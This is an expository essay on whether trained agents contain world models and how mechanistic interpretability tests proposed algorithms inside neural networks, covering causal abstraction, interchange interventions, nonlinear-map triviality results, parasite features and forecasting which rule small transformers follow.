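This proof also uses a switch between two options. For example, a robot can push a door that opens on 70% of pushes. An investigator asks it to press one of two buttons and then push the door 100 times. The red button is a bet that the door will open more than r times, and the green button is a bet that it will open at most r times. A robot that always makes the better bet presses red up to r = 69 and green from r = 70, so the investigator can infer that the door's probability of opening is close to 0.7.

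The argument fails for agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent must identify the action most likely to work, but need not estimate how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent put no useful limit on P. They also tested their method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

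*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings where the agent sees only part of its environment and chance plays a larger role. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) contains further theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty.

### Extracting a model and finding one inside

These theorems prove that an investigator can extract a model of the world from a capable agent's behaviour, but not that the agent has a distinct internal part that serves as this model. In principle, the robot's behaviour could come from an enormous table with a separate entry for every goal and every sequence of past events. The investigator would extract the same 70% from the table, although no entry in it stands for the door's chance of opening. A real network is far too small to hold such a table, so it must compress what it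 has learned. This makes reusable internal parts more plausible but does not guarantee them. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan.

The extracted model may also leave some causal questions open. If two variables change together within a single time step, an agent can achieve all its goals without knowing which affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

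The available tests therefore support different readings:

| Evidence | What success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictions on new but similar cases | A predictive reading for cases of that kind | Everything about the inside |
| Decoding a quantity from the activations | The network carries information about that quantity | Whether it uses the information |
| Altering the decoded quantity and getting the right change in output | A partial-map reading that includes the quantity | How the network calculates it |
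| Learning related tasks from little data | What the network has learned is useful beyond its original task | Which internal parts are responsible |
| Low regret across many interventions or long goals | An investigator could extract a world model from its behaviour | Whether any distinct part holds that model |

Richens and colleagues warn that reasoning from changes to an agent's internal states can be circular, because assuming that the agent will respond sensibly to changes in its internal picture of the world comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. This is a fair warning about using the assumption in a proof, but Li and colleagues tested whether the Othello network would respond correctly. They changed a square in its internal board and checked the predicted moves, which could easily have stayed the same or become nonsense.

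A similar experiment could test whether an orbit network contains Newton's account. Researchers would look for activations that encode the planet's distance from the sun, then change them to represent twice that distance. If the network uses an inverse-square force, the acceleration implied by its next prediction should fall to a quarter of its original value. To support the claim that the network contains a full map, researchers would also have to test the other variables and the steps between them in the same way.

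## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

Doubling the distance that an orbit network stores for a planet would test a claim about the network, not about planets. Here the network is the target system, and the researcher's account of how it works is the model. People who make and test such accounts call their field mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

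### What remains hidden

Hodgkin and Huxley could not observe the charged particles in a membrane, and van Fraassen's empiricism concerns what to believe in such cases. A trained network has no such hidden parts. A researcher can read and overwrite every weight and activation and, with enough patience, check the arithmetic by hand. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe that at this level of detail the causes of a network's behaviour are, in one sense, already fully known. They contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts nobody can measure or change so precisely.

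Nobody knows in advance which shorter description of a network, if any, is correct. Suppose a network with a million weights adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher proposes that it first computes a + b and then adds c. An empiricist can accept the value of every weight and still wonder about this proposal. One person may take it as a summary of the network's outputs, while another takes it to mean that something inside the network holds the intermediate sum and passes it on. Their disagreement is closer to Dennett's question about gliders than to the question about electrons, because both people can inspect every weight, just as anyone watching a glider can see every cell of the grid.

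*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) raises the worry that there may be no test of whether a feature inside a network is real, and answers it with the no-miracles argument. As with the ether, that argument is weaker the more easily wrong descriptions pass researchers' tests.

### Causal abstraction

To test the proposal about addition, the researcher first writes it as a structural causal model:

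- S = a + b
- Output = S + c

The researcher also needs an alignment map, which says which internal states of the network correspond to which values of S. In the simplest case it picks out one unit whose activation is supposed to equal S. The test is called an interchange intervention and has three steps:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the unit's activation.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, but overwrite the unit with the recorded value and let the later layers respond.
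3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

For example, the base could be (1, 2, 3), for which the undisturbed network outputs 6, and the source (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9. The algorithm adds 9 to the base's c, which is 3, and outputs 12. The network passes the test if it also outputs 12. An output of 6 would mean that overwriting the unit made no difference. An output of 15, the source's own total, would suggest that the unit already includes c.

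This pair of inputs is a weak test, however. Each number in the source is 3 larger than the one in the base, so swapping in the sum of any two of them raises the total by 6. A unit that held b + c would also produce 12, because 11 + 1 is 12. A less regular source separates the possibilities:

| Source, with (1, 2, 3) as the base | Output if the unit holds a + b | If it holds a + c | If it holds b + c |
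|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 6, 10) | 13 | 16 | 17 |

Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree on 970 of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy is 97%. If they agree on every pair, and for every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least as far as swaps of this kind are concerned. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write the general condition as

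τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates i into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state with τ must give the same state as translating the intervention with ω and then running the algorithm under it.

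A variable in the algorithm can correspond to several units in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand in which one unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, with any negative result replaced by zero. If x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 3, the units output 2 and 0. Their outputs are equal only when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so together they encode whether the inputs are equal, although neither does alone.

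In trained networks, a variable is often spread over many units, each of which also helps to carry other variables. In that case, the alignment map begins with a reversible function, φ, that expresses all the activations in a layer in new coordinates. Researchers swap one or more of these coordinates, apply φ in reverse to get ordinary activations, and let the network continue. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that had learned to detect whether the objects matched in both of two pairs or in neither. In an earlier study, researchers could find no sets of units that corresponded to "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", but they found the correspondence after rotating the axes of a hidden layer.

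The method behind that result, distributed alignment search, finds φ by training. Researchers choose how many coordinates will represent each variable. Gradient descent then adjusts φ, with the network's weights fixed, so that the outputs after each swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible. Researchers measure accuracy on pairs they kept out of training. Because they train φ to produce the same kind of match that they later count as evidence, how strongly that match supports the proposed algorithm depends on how freely φ can vary.

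### Any algorithm in any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits φ to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
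- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order of layers, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Most of these are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost always satisfy the second, if one ignores rounding.

The addition example shows roughly why the theorem holds. Suppose the network really adds b and c first. Its activations still differ for every input, so a complicated enough φ can identify the input from them, calculate a + b, and put the result in a coordinate of its own. After a researcher swaps 9 into that coordinate, φ in reverse can supply any activations that make the later layers output 12, and the third condition guarantees that some exist. The network therefore passes the test even though φ computes a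 + b and maps the swapped value to activations that give the right output.

A theorem of this kind might have little practical importance if nobody could find such maps. Sutter and colleagues therefore looked for them, using small reversible neural networks as φ. They began with the task of comparing two pairs, using three-layer networks with 16 units per layer. When φ was only a rotation, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which a researcher might take as a sign that the network stops keeping the two comparisons separate there. The more flexible φ removed the drop, and it also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

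The next experiments used the publicly available Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should predict "Juana" as the next word. The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the two names recur in their original order or in reverse. With a flexible φ, this algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. Untrained models can't do the task, so they fail the fifth condition and the theorem doesn't cover this result. The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect accuracy from the start.

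Sutter and colleagues had difficulty finding suitable maps for one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer from it. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of φ, probably because the maps were too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasise how hard suitable maps were to find, but this difficulty did not arise in the Pythia experiments, so one cannot rely on bad maps being hard to find.

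### Newman, Putnam and Searle

Philosophers discussed this problem before neural networks existed. According to *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), Bertrand Russell held that science reveals only structural properties of reality. In 1928 Max Newman objected that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. Suppose someone claims only that five things stand in some relation with the structure of a certain family tree. Any five pebbles satisfy this claim, because one can name each pebble after a family member and call one pebble "related" to another whenever the first pebble's namesake is the parent of the second's. The claim therefore requires only that there be at least five things. To say more, one has to specify the relation itself, such as parenthood, as well as its structure.

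An unrestricted φ gives a researcher the same freedom to invent relations. Instead of enough pebbles, the researcher needs the network to have a different pattern of activations for every input, which is why the theorem of Sutter and colleagues includes that condition. The claim about the network has slightly more content than the claim about pebbles, because the network's inputs and outputs have fixed meanings. But the algorithm's inner variables add nothing to that content, much as Chalmers found that we learn little from a loosely matched model beyond its predictions.

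In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states. The Coke machine is an example. Suppose it receives three 5-cent coins and goes from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, then back to 1. Meanwhile, a rock passes through four slightly different physical conditions. If someone matches the first and last conditions to state 1, the second to state 2 and the third to state 3, the rock has gone through the machine's states in order. John Searle argued in 1992 that by such standards the wall behind him was running a word processor. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the argument works only because one can almost always find such a mapping.

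Chalmers and others replied that a machine must also be disposed to respond correctly to inputs it never received. Putnam's matching doesn't specify what the rock would have done if the second coin had been a 10-cent piece. Chalmers added that the machine's state should have several parts, each realised in the physical system. Interchange interventions impose both requirements because they set one variable at a time to a value it would not otherwise have had. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is therefore more troubling than Putnam's argument, and Geiger, Harding and Icard call it an even stronger version of that argument.

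They themselves accept part of the conclusion. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and they grant that, in a minimal sense, a network implements an algorithm under any map at all. Anyone who has such a map has perfect control, because it shows exactly how to change the activations to get each result the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. To separate the ones that do, they discuss restricting the maps, checking whether the account holds for new inputs, and preferring simpler algorithms.

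### Restricting the maps

If φ can only rotate the axes or apply some other linear function, it cannot identify each input and look up an answer. In the Pythia experiments, accuracy with rotations rose roughly as the model learned the task, as it should if the test measures something about the model. But accuracy with rotations was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the restriction is not perfect.

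There is also some independent reason to favour linear maps, because each layer starts from weighted sums and so can directly use a quantity that lies along one direction. But networks do not always store quantities this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, and which had learned to repeat lists of symbols. These networks used a vector's direction to record which symbol they had seen, and its size to record the symbol's position in the list. A linear search would miss such a variable, so its failure is not good evidence that an algorithm is absent. However, the three knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that was stored nonlinearly.

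Even a linear map can combine parts of a network that are separate in its computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, two years before the general theorem. They constructed a network that returns its input, x. It has three hidden units, with activations x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first unit therefore has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0.

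Suppose the base is 5 and the source is 9. Swapping the third unit changes the output to 9, as it should. Suppose a researcher instead swaps the coordinate that lies halfway between the directions of the first two units. The first unit differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the swap splits this difference evenly between the two units, so their activations become 7 and 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 5 = 9. The swap produces the right answer by using the first unit, which carries the information but affects nothing, to change the second unit, which normally carries no information.

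Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences like the one about the mango. They searched for a direction that records which of the two people was named first. They looked in the eighth MLP layer, which consists of ordinary units, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A successful swap should make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how far each swap reduced its preference for the right one, measured in log-odds, where more than 100% means that the preference was reversed on average:

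| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The entire MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part with no effect on later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus the part with no effect on later layers | 127.5% | 63.1% |

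Swapping one direction in the MLP layer had a larger effect than swapping the whole layer. This makes sense if the search had combined a disconnected direction with a dormant one, but would be strange if the layer normally passed on the information. The layer has 3,072 units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on later layers. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, kept nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part. It also had support from a calculation that did not use the search. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction would most affect the attention heads known to copy the name, and swapping along that direction reduced the preference by 111.5%.

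Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their maps.

The addition example shows why the dispute is hard to settle. A layer could have two units, one equal to a + b + c and the other to a + b − c, with the network outputting only the first. Half their sum is a + b, and half their difference is c, so a researcher can rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get these as coordinates. If the original input has c = 3 and the researcher swaps in a + b from (4, 5, 6), the coordinates become 9 and 3, and the first unit becomes 12. The proposed algorithm passes this test for every pair of inputs, even though the first unit had already computed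 the full sum.

In another network, one unit holds a + b, another holds c, and the output is their sum. This network seems to carry out the algorithm, but it is just the previous network rotated and rescaled, so a method that treats all rotations alike cannot tell the two apart. Makelov and colleagues notice that the same is true of their three-unit example. They reply that in the real cases the rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. This seems a good reason to take the division into components seriously, but it doesn't settle how to choose axes within a component.

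Some recent work offers a reason to do that too. Both of my addition networks are linear, so their individual units have no special role. But most units in real networks apply a nonlinear function to their own activation, so rotating the axes before that step changes the computation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) compares two networks of similar design whose layers agree up to a linear map. It proves that if the task is hard enough and the networks use their nonlinear functions, the individual axes must also match, apart from their order and scale.

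### Features that the network never connects

A more general version of the problem can also arise when φ is restricted to linear functions. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm that is wrong for English: it uses a singular verb if the subject is a man and a plural verb if it is a woman. They used a Pythia model with a billion weights, which handles verbs correctly, so it should follow "the woman" with "is". They nonetheless found a map under which swapping the subject's gender changed which verb the model gave the higher probability.

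The model's activations for sentences about men and women differ along one direction, because the model tracks gender to choose between "he" and "she". Moving the activations along another direction makes plural verbs more likely. The map connects the two directions, so that a difference in gender pushes the activations towards plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always do this perfectly if both directions exist and the groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the variation within each group. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, they allowed a rotation followed by a linear function of two coordinates, and rotations alone worked less consistently.

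The same thing happened with a proposal that, unlike the rule about women and plural verbs, researchers had made seriously. When people add two-digit numbers, they carry a one if the last digits add up to more than 9. A standard benchmark suggests that language models may do the same. Sutter and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They took 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and swapped in the absence of a carry from 18 + 11, which should change the answer to 81. They found a map that produced such changes reliably.

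They then removed the two dimensions the map used. The model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. So the model hardly seems to need the supposed carry variable to add. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of a network can compensate for a missing one, so this is strong evidence but not proof. They could also train a map to make the presence of a carry change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no account of carrying would predict.

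They found that checking where ordinary inputs lie may help to detect such cases. In genuine number agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lie in the region where the model prefers plural verbs. In the gender example, sentences about women lay in the singular region along with those about men, and only the swap moved them out. Researchers can make this check without knowing the correct algorithm.

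*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three common swap methods, including distributed alignment search, and found that all three often move activations away from their normal range. A swap can give the right output and still reveal little about how the network ordinarily operates if the network never enters the resulting state by itself. *Position* (2026) lists unstated assumptions behind causal claims in this field, including that a swap does not activate dormant parallel pathways. Makelov's example violates this assumption.

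Limiting the maps thus removes the worst of the triviality, because φ can no longer supply all of the algorithm's computation. But an algorithm can still link a real distinction among inputs to a real influence on outputs when the network itself does not connect them. To rule this out, researchers need evidence about the connection, for example from removing the part or tracing which earlier components write the variable and which later ones read it. Alternatively, they can make assumptions about the network. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that a certain algorithm can recover a causal abstraction without anyone proposing one first, but the result depends on a "low-rank" assumption, which suits systems where many small parts carry out similar functions. Researchers must still check whether a given network satisfies this assumption.

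### Asking for success on new inputs

Researchers can test an alignment map the way a forecaster tests a model, on cases not used to fit it. In the Pythia experiments, the flexible maps scored well on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names, not how the model detects the order of any two names.

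Geiger, Harding and Icard consider generalization to new cases the most useful way to separate explanatory accounts from empty ones. They think an unrestricted map would do as well as a causal explanation if we only wanted to describe one network's behaviour on a fixed list of inputs. But we almost always want to know what the network will do with other inputs, or after more training. They imagine a child who is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, a child who can tell up from down should also be able to do it with a pair of arrows. If the child fails with arrows, whatever represented "same" in the earlier test did so only for a limited range of things.

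They also cite evidence from language models. Jing Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that locating a network's causal variables with linear maps helps to predict whether the network will succeed on variants of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two limits may be asked the same question in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. It tends to answer correctly when it applies the procedure it already uses to the new question. An account that yields such predictions has content beyond the outputs used to find it. According to Newman's objection, a purely structural claim would lack such content.

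How much success on new inputs shows depends on how those inputs differ from the old ones. The map from gender to verbs also worked on sentences kept out of its training, so an ordinary holdout test does not rule out parasite features. Researchers would need inputs on which a real mechanism and a spurious connection should behave differently. Failure can also be ambiguous. If the child answers wrongly about arrows, the proposed algorithm may never have described how the child compared faces, or it may have described that correctly while the child does something else with arrows.

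### Preferring simpler accounts

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a reason to prefer short and general algorithms. People use such algorithms to describe tasks, and there is evidence that both people and neural networks learn in ways that favour solutions with short descriptions. If so, a short algorithm that fits a network is more likely to be the one the network learned, and to predict what the network will do next.

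The account has to include the alignment map φ. "Add a and b, then add c" is a short description, but if φ needs a million numbers to find a + b in the activations, the full description is long. Counting both parts would penalise maps that recognise individual inputs, as Dennett's test penalises a pattern with too many exceptions. Accuracy alone cannot provide this penalty. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, every circuit, meaning a part of a network that does a particular job, is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

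Sutter and colleagues compare the choice to an older debate about probes, in which researchers proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but didn't agree on one. Researchers likewise have no agreed rule for deciding whether, for example, a two-point gain in accuracy justifies doubling the size of the map φ.

Even with a rule, several equally simple explanations might fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, and asked whether only one explanation passes the field's tests, which would make it identifiable. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three units and had learned exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", as "A without B, or B without A", or in many longer ways.

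The researchers first proposed algorithms and looked for them in the network. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the other direction, first finding 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone and then interpreting the units in them. Each part allowed an average of 536 consistent assignments of logic gates to units, or about 45,500 in all. These interpretations had to agree with the activations and the final output, but they did not have to pass interchange interventions.

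Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of interpreted parts from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted part. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one, and they doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it involves one more unit.

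A well-chosen experiment could distinguish the observationally equivalent chains and forks, whereas the 159 rival alignments have already passed every interchange intervention. Someone can still intervene on the units in other ways, but the network's equations already determine the results, so the intervention would not reveal any fact that could not already be worked out from them. The researcher has to decide which interventions an algorithm should predict the effects of, and different decisions may favour different alignments.

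The counts probably overstate the conflict, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of a network. A network can compute the same thing twice, as a system with backup parts does, in which case both explanations may be correct. Two different algorithms for the same computation are harder to accept, and the XOR network had perfect alignments with both candidate algorithms.

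The tasks were also very simple. An XOR network has only four combinations of inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few cases that could distinguish rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, but showed no clear decline after that. This suggests that more demanding training leaves fewer rival explanations. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that reproduced those layers' results. They accept that large language models might not have the same problem, but say that anyone who thinks so needs to show why it would disappear.

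## Interpreting networks in order to predict or control them

Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect alignments for one tiny XOR network, so anyone who wants a single explanation needs another criterion for choosing it. Some researchers want the explanation that identifies the parts the network really uses, while others keep whichever one helps them predict or change the network's behaviour. Both groups study the same networks with much the same tools, but they disagree about what an explanation should match.

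Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi want explanations that describe real parts. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* they accept an explanation as valid only if it meets four conditions:

- It is about the network itself, not a larger product that adds search tools or a method for choosing among the network's outputs.
- It refers to real entities inside the network, not to convenient idealisations.
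- It gives an unbroken chain of causes from input to output.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness treats the explanation as a map of the network, and the four conditions require it. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi let the user decide how exact the match must be. Someone who wants a guarantee about a critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to monitor or steer it, so how faithful an explanation must be still depends on its purpose.

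Several explanations may meet all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with a case in which two research groups explained the same network's solution to the same task by mechanisms that contradict each other. To choose between such explanations, they collect virtues from the philosophy of science, meaning properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three of these the most important: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. An explanation is fruitful if it makes data probable that nobody had when they proposed it. It is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the value of

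log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data it was built on. Suppose an account of a network's arithmetic leaves some errors unexplained, and a researcher adds that the network treats the number 47 differently. Stating this exception takes 20 bits. If it makes the data 2⁵ times more probable, the score changes by 5 − 20 = −15, so the exception is an ad hoc patch. If it makes the data 2⁵⁰ times more probable, the score rises by 30, and the original account was easy to improve.

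Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity. Explanations can rank differently depending on whether one compares the number of entities they contain, the length of their descriptions or the length of the shortest programs that generate them. They also find that people who study circuits seldom connect their explanations of related tasks or appeal to general principles.

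An instrumentalist can also value fruitfulness, but as the goal rather than as a sign of truth. The two attitudes would lead to different conclusions if something inside a network helped researchers forecast its behaviour without producing that behaviour.

### Forecasting which rule a network will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such a case in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (This is not the Li who led the Othello study.) They wanted to use a network's activations on familiar inputs to predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones, an aim they call instrumentalist.

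They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules gave the same answer for every training string:

- Equal count: a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- Nesting: a string is valid if it also never has more closings than openings at any point, reading from the left.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like "(())", and half satisfied neither, like "(()(". Li and colleagues kept out of training all strings that satisfied only one rule, such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order.

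The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. For each of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues trained 15 networks that differed in their random starting weights or the order of the training data. Every network correctly classified at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kinds.

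The networks behaved very differently on 1,000 strings for which the two rules give different answers. Sixty-six accepted every string, as the equal-count rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of them, which is nearly what the nesting rule requires, but only three rejected them all. Eighteen one-layer networks accepted a string whenever its first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They could not have relied on this test for the kinds of strings used in training, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training, and that these networks had learned to suppress it only on those kinds of strings.

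To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers looked at how its attention heads distributed their attention at the end of each familiar string. They called a position a violation if the closing parentheses up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In "())(((", only the third position is a violation. They classed a head as hierarchical if it gave every violation more attention than any other position, or every violation less, on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. A network can compare the total counts without distinguishing violations from other positions, so a hierarchical head suggests that the network follows the nesting rule.

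Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head later rejected most of the separating strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, since 32% of the networks that rejected most of the strings had none.

Li and colleagues then compared three ways of forecasting how networks they had set aside would behave. The scores below give the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen network that follows nesting above a randomly chosen one that does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

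| Basis of the forecast | Networks with familiar training settings | Networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Its depth, width and weight decay alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The forecast based on the settings alone was the best one when the settings were familiar, and looking inside the network was unnecessary. But that forecast was hardly better than guessing when the settings were new, while the two forecasts that used attention still worked fairly well.

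The five statistics include the largest attention weight and the average position of the attention, and none of them refers to nesting. They predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, so predicting well did not require recognising a hierarchical pattern. But the program that used the statistics had to learn from networks whose behaviour on the separating strings was already known, whereas anyone who understands the two rules could have thought of looking for hierarchical heads before that behaviour was known.

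### Removing the pattern

Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads help produce the nesting rule by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes the pattern but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. They distinguished two types of hierarchical head. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last position in the string is itself a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other positions.

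In networks with violation-detecting heads, flattening the attention made the network reject fewer of the separating strings, as one would expect if the heads support nesting. In networks with sign-matching heads, it made the network reject more of them. Both types of head were about equally good signs that a network follows nesting, but the sign-matching heads made networks follow the rule less. Li and colleagues found the same difference when they flattened one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

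The way Li and colleagues sorted the heads for this comparison weakens the result. They sorted them by their behaviour on the separating strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the separating ones. When the heads were sorted by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, flattening the attention tended to weaken nesting for both types. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can accompany a rule while working against it, but not that this was true of most of the heads behind the forecasts.

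The flattening lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and separating strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested it only on familiar strings might have concluded that the heads hardly matter. Li and colleagues suggest that backup parts make up for the loss on familiar strings and become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, but the two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In 59 of the networks, at least one early head put substantial attention on the main auxiliary in familiar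 sentences, and these networks were more likely to move the correct verb in unfamiliar ones. Disabling the heads changed the results by less than one percentage point, so they neither helped nor hindered the main-auxiliary rule measurably. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the parentheses task as a proof that such cases exist, not as a general finding.

An attention head can predict that a network will follow a rule that the head interferes with, just as a barometer can predict a storm it does not cause. Whatever leads a network to learn nesting may also produce sign-matching heads as a by-product, or these heads may help on familiar strings and malfunction on others. The prediction should hold as long as training produces the head and the rule together. As the Lucas critique suggests, an engineer who tried to remove the rule by penalising the attention pattern during training might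 eliminate the pattern but leave the rule in place.

Li and colleagues also had advantages that engineers usually lack. They knew the two candidate rules in advance and could compare many similar networks whose behaviour they had measured, whereas a company with one large language model has neither advantage. Causes may also make better predictors when they can be found. In the study of language models by Jing Huang and colleagues, causal features predicted errors on new inputs better than other features did.

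This study is only partly instrumentalist. Li and colleagues believe that some networks really follow the nesting rule, including on untested strings, but they make no claim about the mechanism behind nesting. In Williams and Drayson's table, this position belongs in the row for inputs and outputs and the column for belief.

### Choosing the questions

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to track the photographs. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so a few matched by chance.

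*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks have a similar weakness, because many of them produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes to treat an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that answers questions about the network in its place. Researchers who test one make three choices:

- the questions, and how much each one counts, written μ
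- the explanations they will consider, written 𝓔
- the measure of error, written D

The score of an explanation e is then its average error:

L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q), over questions q drawn according to μ

A small example from the same paper shows how much the questions matter. A network takes an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two inner units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The three proposed explanations are that only A matters, that only B matters, and that both do. An explanation that omits a unit treats it as fixed at 0.

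| Question | Network's output | "Only A" | "Only B" | "Both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
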